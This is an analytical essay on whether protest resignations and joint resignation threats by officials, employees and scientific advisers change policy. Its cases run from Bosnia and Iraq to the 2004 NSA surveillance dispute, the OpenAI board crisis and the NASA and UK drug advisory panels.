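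American policy on Bosnia did change. In August 1995, three years after Kenney resigned, NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb forces, and a peace agreement followed in November. The massacre of about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica that July explains the timing much better than the resignations do. The resignations may still have helped. Harris and Walker had spent much of the time in between lobbying for intervention and for an end to the arms embargo on Bosnia. Congress voted that summer to lift the embargo, which put pressure on President Clinton to find an alternative. Kenney had changed his mind by then, and in April 1995 he argued that other people had greatly exaggerated the number of deaths.

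Officials in both the United States and Britain resigned over the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Three American diplomats, John Brady Kiesling, John Brown and Ann Wright, left in the weeks before it, without visibly affecting the decision. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the British Cabinet on 17 March. In his resignation speech to the House of Commons that evening, he said he doubted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term, and investigators later found none. The next day 139 Labour members voted that the case for war was unproven, up from about 120 three weeks earlier. Cook may have persuaded some of the extra rebels, but the Conservative opposition supported the war, so the government could win without them.

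Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned the same week because she believed the invasion was illegal. She made no speech, and her resignation letter became public only in 2005, two years too late to affect the invasion. The government had removed a passage indicating that the attorney general had at first shared the view of the Foreign Office lawyers, but the passage soon leaked. The letter gave journalists something specific to ask about. Weeks later, after parts of the attorney general's confidential advice had leaked too, the government published the advice in full. In 2010 Wilmshurst testified to the official inquiry into the war, as did her superior, Michael Wood, who had given ministers much the same legal view and had stayed.

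Josh Paul worked in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers. He resigned in October 2023 because the Biden administration was rushing weapons to Israel for the war in Gaza and, he said, left no room to argue about it internally. In July 2024, twelve former officials who had resigned over the same policy issued a joint statement. Biden had held back one shipment of heavy bombs that May, but he gave Israel's planned attack on the city of Rafah as his reason, and most other deliveries continued. Paul kept an audience longer than most. When an official resigned over Iran in March 2026, Democracy Now! asked Paul for comment in *Trump’s Counterterrorism Chief Resigns over Iran War*.

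### The departures from the CDC

On 27 August 2025 the White House moved to fire Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), less than a month after she took office. She later told a Senate committee that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding blanket approval. Monarez had refused to sign off and did not resign, but four of the agency's senior leaders resigned that day, including Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, and Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the centre responsible for immunisation.

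Their resignations gave the public new information. Daskalakis said that nobody from his centre had ever briefed Kennedy, and Houry testified beside Monarez in September. A week after the departures, California, Oregon and Washington announced an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice. The resignations may have strengthened the states' case, but Kennedy had already replaced the government's entire panel of vaccine advisers in June, and the states also objected to that.

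The resignations did not stop the changes at the agency. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director. In December, on the new panel's advice, the CDC dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. The four had probably lost most of their influence before they left, so staying seems unlikely to have prevented this.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 17 March Joe Kent, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, became the first senior American official to resign over the war, according to Truthout's *Trump's Top Counterterrorism Official Resigns in Protest Over Iran War*. He wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat and that pressure from Israel and its American lobby had led the United States to start the war.

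Kent was a Trump supporter whose military record had made him popular with the president's base, so by resigning he gave up political standing as well as a job. Kim (2026), in *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, reports that Trump responded that he had always thought Kent "weak on security". When Trump nominated Kent a year earlier, he had praised him for hunting down terrorists all his adult life.

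Kent may have given up less by resigning than it seemed. The FBI was already investigating whether he had leaked classified information, according to Semafor's *FBI investigates national security aide who resigned over war* and Tucker's *FBI investigating whether Southwest Washington's Joe Kent leaked classified info* (2026). If Kent knew about the investigation, he might have expected to lose the post anyway. Neither article establishes that he knew, and Trump's allies had an obvious motive for calling him a leaker after he resigned.

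Kent's claim was also difficult for outsiders to check because the evidence about Iran was secret, whereas anyone could examine David Parnas's reasons for distrusting missile-defence software. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, disagreed with Kent on many other subjects but said he was right that there was no credible evidence of an imminent threat. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that he had received all the briefings and that the threat was clear. Kent's opponents could also discuss his accusation about Israel and his past links to far-right figures instead of his claim.

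Policy moved somewhat in the following months. In June the two countries signed a memorandum aimed at ending the war, and both chambers of Congress voted for the first time to end it (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). In September the House voted a third time to end the war, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (Rashid, 2026, *House Votes for Third Time to End Iran War*). By then American airstrikes had resumed. In early December talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes (ABC News, 2026, *Iran live updates*).

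Kent may have made it easier for Republicans to oppose the war, but no evidence so far connects his resignation to any of their votes. Unease among Trump's supporters could have caused both. The evidence would be better if a Republican who had backed the war cited Kent as a reason for changing sides.

Two more senior departures show how uncertain any count of protest resignations is. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had warned years earlier against a war with Iran. She announced her resignation in May, but her letter gave her husband's cancer as the reason, according to Associated Press' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director* (2026). The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, left in September amid reported tensions with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. ABC News' *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (2026) quotes him thanking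 Hegseth for his support. Neither is a protest resignation on this evidence, but under Weisband and Franck's definition either could become one if the person criticises the government within two years of leaving.

### Why moderates may leave first

Resignations also change who is left to carry out the next policy. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models mathematically which officials leave and which stay. Policies lie on a line, with the current policy at 0. A left-wing president wants a policy below 0, and a right-wing president wants one above it. The official in the main version of the model is right-wing, and the results for left-wing officials are a mirror image.

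The model covers two presidential terms, and each follows the same steps:

1. The president and the official separately try to turn their aims into a workable proposal. More effort makes success more likely but costs more. Policymaking is "centralised" when the president can develop proposals without relying on the agency.
2. The president chooses a proposal or keeps the current policy.
3. The official either helps to carry out the choice or quits. If she quits, someone who doesn't care about policy replaces her and the policy goes ahead.

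An official who stays gains or loses by how much closer or further the new policy is than the old one from what she wants. If the old policy is 0, the new policy is x and her ideal is b, this is |b| − |b − x|. An official who quits gets zero, because she takes no part in carrying out the policy. She therefore quits in the first term if she would lose more by carrying out the policy than she can expect to gain by still being in government in the second.

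Suppose a left-wing president imposes a policy of −0.2. Every official with an ideal above 0 loses 0.2 by staying, because the policy has moved that much further from what they want. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the next president will be a right-winger whose ideal is 0.75. In the model, an official whose ideal is 0.5 can expect to gain about 0.11 under that president, or 0.06 after allowing for the chance that the left wins again. An official whose ideal is 1.5 can expect to gain about 0.50, or 0.25 after the same allowance. The moderate quits because a gain of 0.06 does not make up for losing 0.2. The more extreme official stays because she wants a large change and a friendly president could deliver much of it.

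Some moderates stay under a president from their own side whose policy they find too extreme, hoping to write a milder one later, but most leave. After power has changed hands a few times, the agencies keep committed extremists and people with little interest in policy. Presidents still gain from centralising because they get the policy they want now, while the loss of capable staff mainly hurts a later president from the other party.

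Much of this depends on the model's assumptions. The official cannot obstruct the policy or stop it by leaving. The president thinks only about the current term and, in the main version, is not constrained by Congress or the courts. The model leaves out pay and other people's reactions, so no colleague resigns in response and no legislator asks why the official left. Because the model assumes that quitting leaves the policy unchanged, it cannot be evidence for that claim. Despite the paper's title, the model describes quiet exits as well as protests.

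The evidence that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite only partly fits the model. Earlier studies found that more civil servants leave after a change of party, especially at senior levels, as one would expect. But they also found more departures among people whose views were furthest from the new president's, and under the model those people should be the most willing to wait.

### Should opponents stay and resist?

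When Kent resigned, Gabbard replied that it was up to the president to decide whether Iran posed a threat. Her reply suggests a democratic objection to resisting from inside. Voters choose a president to make such decisions, and an official who stays to delay or weaken them overrides that choice without the voters knowing. In 2018 an anonymous official wrote in the New York Times that he and his colleagues were working to frustrate parts of Trump's agenda. Readers could not tell who was doing this or which decisions they had blocked. The writer, Miles Taylor of the Department of Homeland Security, identified himself only in 2020, after he had left. By resigning and explaining why, an official leaves the decision with the president and lets the public judge the objection.

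Dean Acheson left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy without protesting publicly. According to Shapiro, Acheson thought he had no right to cripple an elected president's policies by starting a sensational public debate. Weisband and Franck disagreed with Acheson about staying silent. They also accepted that staying in office to subvert a policy could be a defensible alternative to resigning publicly when the issue was important enough.

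The democratic objection applies to secret obstruction, not to every reason for staying. An official who stays can argue in meetings, use the State Department's Dissent Channel or openly refuse an unlawful order, and the president still knows what is happening.

Those who favour staying reply that a resignation leaves the work to people with fewer scruples. Kent's later comments lend this some support. Raw Story's *Ex-Trump official claims president is being misled by his own team* (2026) reports that on 30 November, eight months after he left, Kent complained that Trump was still getting "the same reckless advice" and needed advisers with "independent minds". Kent's resignation had removed one of the sceptics. But Trump had said "we don't want those people" about officials who did not consider Iran a threat, so Kent might soon have lost his access or his job if he had stayed.

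The reply is stronger for someone who still has influence, as Warren Christopher did when he negotiated for the hostages after Vance left. A senior title does not guarantee that influence. In April 2026 Hegseth removed the Army's top general, an ally of Army secretary Driscoll. The general's replacement later cancelled a drone programme that Driscoll had championed, while Driscoll was still secretary.

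## When does a threat by several people to resign together work?

Most of the officials who resigned over Iraq, Gaza or Iran left one at a time, and their governments could replace them. In their model of such departures, Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that someone else steps in and the policy goes ahead. People who make a joint resignation threat warn that they will all leave unless a decision changes. They hope that replacing them all would be too hard for the policy to go ahead, so that the decision changes and nobody has to leave.

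### The bargaining logic

A decision-maker has reason to yield when the expected cost of the resignations exceeds the value of the decision. Suppose a manager values a decision at £20 million, and the ten engineers who run her plant object to it. Replacing each engineer would cost £1 million, and losing all ten would also stop the plant, which would cost another £30 million. If only one engineer threatens to resign, she stands to lose at most £1 million, so she goes ahead. If all ten would resign, going ahead would cost her £40 million, so she gives way.

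If one outsider is willing and able to keep the plant running, the ten departures cost the manager only £10 million, and she goes ahead. Much the same happens if one of the ten engineers stays. The other nine departures cost her £9 million, so she could pay the tenth engineer almost £11 million to stay and still do better than by giving way.

The threat can also fail if the manager doubts that everyone will carry it out. If she thinks each engineer is 95 per cent likely to resign, independently of the others, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten will go. The expected cost of going ahead is then about £27 million, so she gives in. If she thinks each is 90 per cent likely to resign, the chance that all ten will go falls to 35 per cent and the expected cost to about £19.5 million, so she goes ahead. A threat is more robust when the cost rises steadily with the number who leave, because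 it can still work if a few people back out.

The engineers must also prefer leaving to staying if the others leave. Each will weigh losing their pay against working in a nearly empty plant on something they object to. Whether it makes sense for an engineer to leave may depend on whether everyone else does, so people planning a joint threat have to find out what their colleagues will do.

### Surveillance in March 2004

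After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without court warrants. He renewed the programme periodically, and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified each renewal as lawful. By early March 2004 Justice Department lawyers had concluded that part of the programme lacked adequate legal support. Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal.

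Bush renewed the programme anyway on 11 March, with a certification by the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), the NSA's director was comfortable continuing on that basis. Bush therefore had a substitute for Comey's signature, but he still risked losing much of the leadership of the Justice Department and the FBI.

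Comey drafted a resignation letter and believed eight other officials were ready to resign too, including the FBI director, Robert Mueller. One of them, Daniel Levin, had given Comey a signed letter to use however he saw fit. Ashcroft's chief of staff asked Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. But the group was less united than Comey thought. James Baker, another of the eight, told investigators he had considered resigning and decided to stay. He feared what it would mean for the rule of law if the White House was willing to tolerate mass resignations, and he wanted to protect the lawyers in his office.

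At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the FBI from the programme, and that he would have to resign if the president ordered it to continue without further legal advice. A few hours later Comey met Bush alone, refused to certify the programme even until May, and warned him that Mueller was about to resign. Bush then met Mueller, said he did not want him to go, asked what would meet his concerns, and told him to work on the legal problems with Comey and others.

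The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that this instruction averted the mass resignations. The dispute continued. On 16 March Gonzales asked Mueller whether he would resign if the president overrode the department, and Mueller said he would have to consider it seriously. Comey learned the next day that Bush would change the programme.

Gonzales later told investigators that the prospect of resignations was not the reason for the change, but he cited executive privilege and would not elaborate. Bush's memoir suggests that the threat did matter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *George W. Bush on When Senior Officials Threatened to Resign* quotes him as writing that some advisers wanted him to "suffer the walkout" and others wanted him to accept the department's objections. He wrote that he was willing to defend his powers, but "not at any cost." He reportedly feared that his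 administration would implode and that the press would expose the programme, and appointing new officials would not have prevented either.

The threat also gave Bush information. Washingtonian's *Blissful Ignorance* (2010) notes that, by Bush's own account, he first heard of the dispute on 10 March and learned only on 12 March that Comey was running the department. If his staff had told him sooner, the legal argument might have been enough without the threat.

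The officials won a fairly narrow concession. According to Reason's *NSA Surveillance Continued Even After Comey Threatened to Resign*, the monitoring of internet records continued once government lawyers found a new legal theory for it, and Comey stayed for another year. This outcome was consistent with their objection. The FBI's general counsel, who had also been prepared to resign, said the bureau's main concern was the rule of law, not privacy. Someone who opposed the surveillance itself would have gained much less.

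### Jeffrey Clark in January 2021

In the last weeks of Trump's first term, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the Justice Department's civil division, drafted a letter to Georgia's leaders. In it, he falsely stated that the department had identified concerns that might have affected the outcome of the presidential election in several states. The department's two most senior officials, Jeffrey Rosen and Richard Donoghue, refused to sign, and Trump offered to make Clark acting attorney general in Rosen's place.

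The *Report and Recommendation of the Board on Professional Responsibility* (2025), from a D.C. disciplinary case against Jeffrey Clark, describes a call that Donoghue held on 3 January, after Clark told Rosen that he would accept. All but one of the department's division heads were on the call, and everyone on it said they would resign. Donoghue could therefore tell the president that evening what they had said, instead of guessing what they would do.

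At the meeting in the Oval Office, Trump asked what he had to lose by giving Jeffrey Clark a chance. Donoghue answered that Trump would lose the division heads, whom he had chosen himself, and many of the federal prosecutors around the country. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, and his deputy, Patrick Philbin, said they would resign too. Philbin had also been ready to resign in 2004, when he was at the Justice Department.

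Much of the argument was about whether Jeffrey Clark could run the department without these people. He had told Philbin that enough of the staff would stay with him, and he told the meeting that if some people resigned, "so be it". E&E News reports that Donoghue asked Trump what would happen if hundreds of people resigned within 48 hours, and that Steven Engel, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, said Jeffrey Clark would be leading a "graveyard". Trump had a willing replacement for Rosen but not for everyone else. After about two and a half hours, he decided the appointment was not worth "the breakage".

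We rarely have a decision-maker's reason in his own words, and Trump's is close to the bargaining logic. But he also heard other arguments against the appointment. Everyone else at the meeting opposed it, and they told him that the department had investigated the claims of fraud and found nothing that would change the result. If he came to think the plan would fail, he had little to gain from the appointment, and a smaller threat might have been enough. The threat was also easy to believe because these officials had so little to lose by leaving. Most were political appointees whose jobs would probably end with the administration 17 days later.

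The legal scholar Kathleen Clark compares this case with the one in 2004. She argues that when a large number of prominent officials threaten to resign, they can gain a chance to press for change that they might not otherwise have. That chance may not last, because a president who has given way to one joint threat can try to appoint people who are less likely to make another. King (2026), in *DOJ complaint targets DC disciplinary case against Jeff Clark*, reports that Jeffrey Clark returned as Trump's regulatory chief early in the second term, and that the Justice Department has sued to stop the proceedings to disbar him.

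### Resignations one after another

A joint threat is harder to make against an order that one person can carry out alone. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. *How similar are the Saturday Night Massacre and the Comey firing?* (Jacobson, 2017) traces the crisis to testimony that Nixon had secretly recorded his conversations. Cox was demanding some of the tapes. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, who had appointed Cox that May, refused to fire him and resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The third in line, Robert Bork, then fired Cox.

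Nixon needed only one official to carry out the order, and it did not have to be Richardson or Ruckelshaus. Richardson even encouraged Bork to stay on, because he feared leaving the department without a leader. If a president can give the same order to ten officials in turn, and each is 80 per cent likely to refuse, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will comply.

But after a public outcry, Nixon agreed within days to hand over the tapes Cox had sought, and he soon had to accept a new special prosecutor. Lessenberry (2017) credits the episode with helping to start the process that made Gerald Ford president less than ten months later. The resignations made it hard for Nixon to present the dismissal as routine, but the dismissal alone would have caused an outcry, so how much the resignations added is unclear.

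In February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, who led the office, resigned instead. According to ABA Journal's *Senior DOJ officials resign after order to drop case against NYC mayor*, she told the attorney general that "the law does not support a dismissal" and that she was confident Adams was guilty. She also suspected an improper bargain in which Adams would help the administration enforce immigration law.

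Bove moved the case to Washington. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC*, two senior officials there, John Keller and Kevin Driscoll, resigned after he asked them to take it over. In a resignation letter to Bove quoted by NBC DFW, Hagan Scotten, one of the Manhattan prosecutors, predicted that Bove would eventually find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion.

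The next day Bove told the remaining prosecutors in Keller's section to decide among themselves who would sign, News 12 New York reported. Edward Sullivan agreed, reportedly to protect his colleagues. The watchdog group CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* says that one of those who resigned described an offer of a leadership position in return for signing. That offer is like the payment the manager could make to the tenth engineer in the plant example. Even if everyone in the section had refused, Bove could probably have filed the motion himself, and his name appeared on it.

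Bove did not treat the departures as much of a loss either. In the letter accepting Sassoon's resignation, which OPB (2025) quotes, he wrote that she had "lost sight of the oath" by claiming a right to interpret the Constitution against the policies of an elected president. Twenty-one technologists at the U.S. DOGE Service faced the same problem when they resigned together later that month. CREW reports that they objected in a joint letter to the dismissal of colleagues and the mishandling of sensitive data. The administration was trying to shrink the federal workforce, so their departures may have suited it.

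A judge still had to approve the Justice Department's motion to drop the charges against Adams. The department had asked to keep the right to bring them again, which would have left Adams dependent on its goodwill. In April 2025 Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges permanently. He wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain", but a court could not force the department to prosecute. The prosecutors did not save the case, but their letters had made the alleged bargain public and probably made it easier for the judge to end the administration's hold over the mayor.

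### OpenAI in November 2023

The largest of these threats came from employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed an open letter warning that they might join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return, and most of the directors left the board.

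According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. They could therefore move together and carry on the same research. Without that offer, each would have risked unemployment or had to look for work separately, and many might have signed but stayed. Many employees also held a financial interest in OpenAI that depended on the company's success, so staying would have become much less attractive if most of their colleagues left. Leaving was probably the better choice for most of the staff if the others left, and each of them could see from the public list of names how many others had signed.

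The offer also reduced what the directors could gain by refusing to give in. According to the employees' letter, the board had said that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, which was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A board that believed this might have accepted the loss of nearly all its staff. But if those employees then continued the work at Microsoft under Altman, the directors would have lost the company without stopping the work or keeping control over it.

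Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it is unknown how many signatories would have left. The employees wanted their chief executive back and were not protesting over safety. They also had money at stake, including a planned sale of their shares. It is much less certain that AI staff could make a similar threat over safety, because a rival's offer to hire them to continue the work may be of little use to people who want the work to slow down.

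## What happens when members of scientific advisory bodies resign together?

OpenAI's employees could threaten to stop the company's work because they were the ones doing it. Members of an advisory body rarely have that leverage, since they make no decisions and the work can usually continue without them. But the institution benefits from their reputation, because officials can more easily reassure legislators or the public by saying that independent experts have reviewed a programme. When those experts resign together, they withdraw that endorsement.

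The value of the endorsement depends on whether the advisers would leave if the agency ignored them. Suppose an outsider thinks the agency is equally likely to heed its advisers or ignore them. If the advisers always stay when heeded and resign half the time when ignored, then seeing them stay should raise the outsider's estimate that the agency heeds them from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. If they would never resign, their presence is no evidence either way.

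Most advisers give up little by resigning. NASA's safety panel had a budget of $500,000 a year, which paid for each member to work two to five days a month, according to *Testimony of Arthur I. Zygielbaum at Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (Zygielbaum, 2003). Britain's drugs council needed its members for 10 to 15 days a year, according to the UK government's recruitment notice, *Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* (2019). Like David Parnas when he left the missile-defence panel, these advisers kept their main jobs. Their resignations are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but nine experts who leave together are harder to dismiss as merely aggrieved than one who leaves alone.

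### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967. Its nine members had wide access to NASA's sites and staff, but they could only advise the agency's administrator. In March 2002 they reported that the space shuttle's safety had not yet suffered, but that budgets were "not sufficient to improve or even maintain the safety risk level". A month later the panel's chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle. He was more worried about later flights than the next one, because nobody would know for sure when the safety margin had become too small.

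That year NASA removed five of the nine members, including Blomberg, and two of the panel's consultants. Bernard Kauderer, a retired vice admiral, was so upset that he resigned. His departure had no visible effect on the agency. *NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety* (Broad and Hulse, 2003) reported the removals in the New York Times two days after the shuttle Columbia broke up, and some of the former members said NASA had been trying to suppress their criticism.

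NASA had a better defence than the timing suggests. According to Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers* (2003), it had decided in April 2001, eleven months before the critical report, to limit members to six years, and the people it removed had served 12 years on average. The replacements knew the shuttle well, and one of them, Robert Sieck, had been launch director for 52 shuttle flights. But NASA applied the new limit in the middle of members' terms, which Norris Krone, one of the five, called unusual. John Stewart, a consultant who had warned for years about staff cuts, said much of his recent investigative work went unused. Whatever its motive, NASA lost that work because it didn't wait for the panel's next report.

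Columbia's loss only partly confirmed the warnings. The panel had written about budgets, staffing and postponed upgrades, not the foam that broke Columbia's wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed years of limited resources among the accident's organisational causes, but it also found that the panel's record was uneven. In 1996 the panel had concluded that handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks, and the board wrote that these "passing grades proved temporary". Yet a year earlier, the panel had complained of a complacency at NASA that could lead to serious accidents, according to press extracts in Cowing's *September 2003* (2003).

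The board concluded in August 2003 that the panel had lacked influence. Senators on the Appropriations Committee were harsher, saying that the panel had missed signs of danger and that NASA should reconstitute it. On 22 September all nine members and both consultants resigned. Six of the nine members were replacements who had joined after the removals and Kauderer's resignation, so NASA had evidently not chosen people who would tolerate anything.

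The members gave different reasons for resigning. Shirley McCarty, the panel's chair, wrote to NASA administrator Sean O'Keefe that the resignations would leave him and Congress free to "revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission" (NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign*, 2003). She was blunter with the New York Times, saying that the panel felt "a very big sense of frustration" and that NASA had not been receptive when the panel recommended a crew escape system and more independent safety officers (CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*). One member thought resigning was the "honorable thing" to do, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), and others complained that federal law treated them as NASA employees and so limited their independence.

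Zygielbaum, who had joined the panel as a full member three days after the accident, wanted a different kind of body. Under NASA's rules, a safety officer who found a critical problem reported it to the project manager, who could waive the requirement. The officer could then appeal, but only to a more senior manager under the same budget and schedule pressures. In August, a team led by Zygielbaum had proposed that managers should have to ask an independent safety organisation for a waiver. He told the Senate that a full-time board with its own researchers and final authority on safety should sit above that organisation. He said the panel had resigned to make room for a group "whose authority matched its responsibility".

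NASA announced a new panel eight weeks after the resignations. According to NASA (2003), the panel would report every quarter instead of once a year and could call on the agency's engineers for technical help, and none of its members had worked for NASA or its contractors. Congress also required the panel to report to it annually, which made the panel's advice harder for an administrator to ignore. These were real improvements, but the resignations probably contributed only a little to them. The Senate committee had already asked for a new panel, and the resignations mostly saved O'Keefe from having to dismiss the old members.

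The resignations did not give the panel the authority Zygielbaum had asked for. It still only advises, and NASA's administrator can reject its recommendations. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plan for Artemis IV, the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. The panel was worried partly because NASA required an uncrewed test of the lander's descent but not of its return to lunar orbit.

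### Britain's drugs council

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had a stronger legal position than NASA's panel. Ministers had to consult it before changing a drug's classification, though they did not have to follow its advice. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* also required it to have at least 20 members, and at the time six of its seats had to go to people from particular professions. Enough resignations could therefore have left a minister without the council he was legally required to consult.

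David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. He thought the government was wrong to toughen penalties for cannabis, and argued in a journal and in a lecture at King's College London that the drug was less harmful than alcohol or tobacco. On 30 October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him for campaigning against government policy. Two council members, Les King and Marion Walker, resigned within days.

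Johnson met the council on 10 November to reassure the remaining members. He promised to wait for its advice before deciding how to classify a drug, and to explain in writing if he rejected that advice. But he would not reinstate Nutt, and three more members, John Marsden, Ian Ragan and Simon Campbell, resigned after the meeting. By then the council of 31 was down to 25, and six more resignations would have taken it below the legal minimum. Johnson's allies told The Independent that it was still viable and that most members wanted to carry on.

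The dispute also produced general rules. In the week after the dismissal, 28 prominent scientists endorsed a set of principles for the treatment of independent advice, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific advisers demand fresh start with Government*. The three later resignations had not yet happened, which suggests that the dismissal itself prompted the campaign. The following March, the UK government issued its own version, *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010). Under these principles, advisers were free to publish their research and to disagree with policy in public, subject to normal confidentiality. A minister inclined to reject a council's advice should normally meet its chair first and explain the decision publicly afterwards. If Johnson had followed these rules in 2009, he would have found it much harder to justify dismissing Nutt for a lecture.

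One clause, which said that the government and its advisers "should not act to undermine mutual trust", made the protection less certain. *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reports that more than 40 scientists had asked ministers to remove it because it was subjective. The science minister, Lord Drayson, kept it, but said that no one would be dismissed under it without a clearly identified breach. He had dropped another clause, which would have had advisers and government "work together to reach a shared position".

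Polly Taylor, a veterinary anaesthesia specialist with nine years on the council, resigned over the trust clause within a week. She wrote in *Drug adviser Dr Polly Taylor's full resignation letter from the ACMD* that she had full confidence in her colleagues but none in how the government would treat their advice. The council was about to report on mephedrone, a stimulant that shops could still sell legally. Sare (2010), in *Mephedrone*, pointed out that the law required the council to include a vet, and some reporters wondered whether the vacancy would delay a ban.

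Johnson announced the ban within hours of her resignation. Eric Carlin then became the seventh member to resign, criticizing his colleagues as well as the minister. He complained that the council's own recommendation had been "unduly based on media and political pressure". The ban still went ahead.

The next government fixed the problem that Taylor's departure had exposed. It appointed a chairman and nine new members in January 2011. Later that year, Parliament changed the law so that the home secretary no longer had to appoint anyone from medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry or chemistry, according to the official notes to the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* (2011). Ministers said they wanted flexibility to respond to a fast-changing drugs market. The UK Drug Policy Commission, an independent research body, had some sympathy with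 this but warned that the change left no formal requirement for the council to include scientists. It suggested four broad categories of expertise instead.

The government did not say it was responding to the resignations, and its stated reason is believable because new drugs were appearing quickly. But after the change, a specialist who resigned no longer left a seat that the law required someone to fill. The advisers therefore lost some of their bargaining power in 2011, a year after they won better written protection. Neither change brought Nutt back or altered the policy on cannabis. He set up an independent committee on drugs, and Chemistry World's *Former ACMD senior chemist Les King would join new independent drugs committee* reported that King would join it. Its members could publish whatever they liked, but ministers did not have to consult them.

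### The Aduhelm advisers

Doctors and insurers can use a withdrawn endorsement even when the agency that received the advice ignores it. Biogen cut short two nearly identical trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that it sold as Aduhelm, because the drug seemed unlikely to work. After analysing more data, it reported that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside experts whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

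The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, based on a different argument: that Aduhelm cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Committee members Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned within days. Knopman had not voted in November because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim wrote that the approval was "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

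The FDA did not reverse its decision, but the drug failed commercially. Some leading hospitals refused to give it to patients. Biogen halved the initial price of $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving up the drug and wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

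The three resignations may have contributed little to this, because the committee's vote had been public for seven months before anyone resigned, and Medicare's officials could read the trial results themselves. The resignations probably mattered most to people who didn't know about the vote. Patients normally assume that an approved drug has convinced the FDA's experts, and the resignations were a simple way for them to learn that this one had not.

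### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The board's advice was not binding, but at first Axon sometimes followed it. In 2019, for example, the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing that the company would develop Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected, and the board had no time to consider it properly. Nine of its 12 members resigned. Within days of the announcement, Smith said that Axon was pausing the project.

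This is the quickest response in any of these cases, and the resignations very likely contributed to it. An ethics board is useful to a company mainly as reassurance, and it is hard to keep reassuring police departments and schools after three quarters of the board has left over the product. But the plan had already drawn widespread criticism before the resignations, and Axon had little to lose by pausing because the drone was still only a concept.

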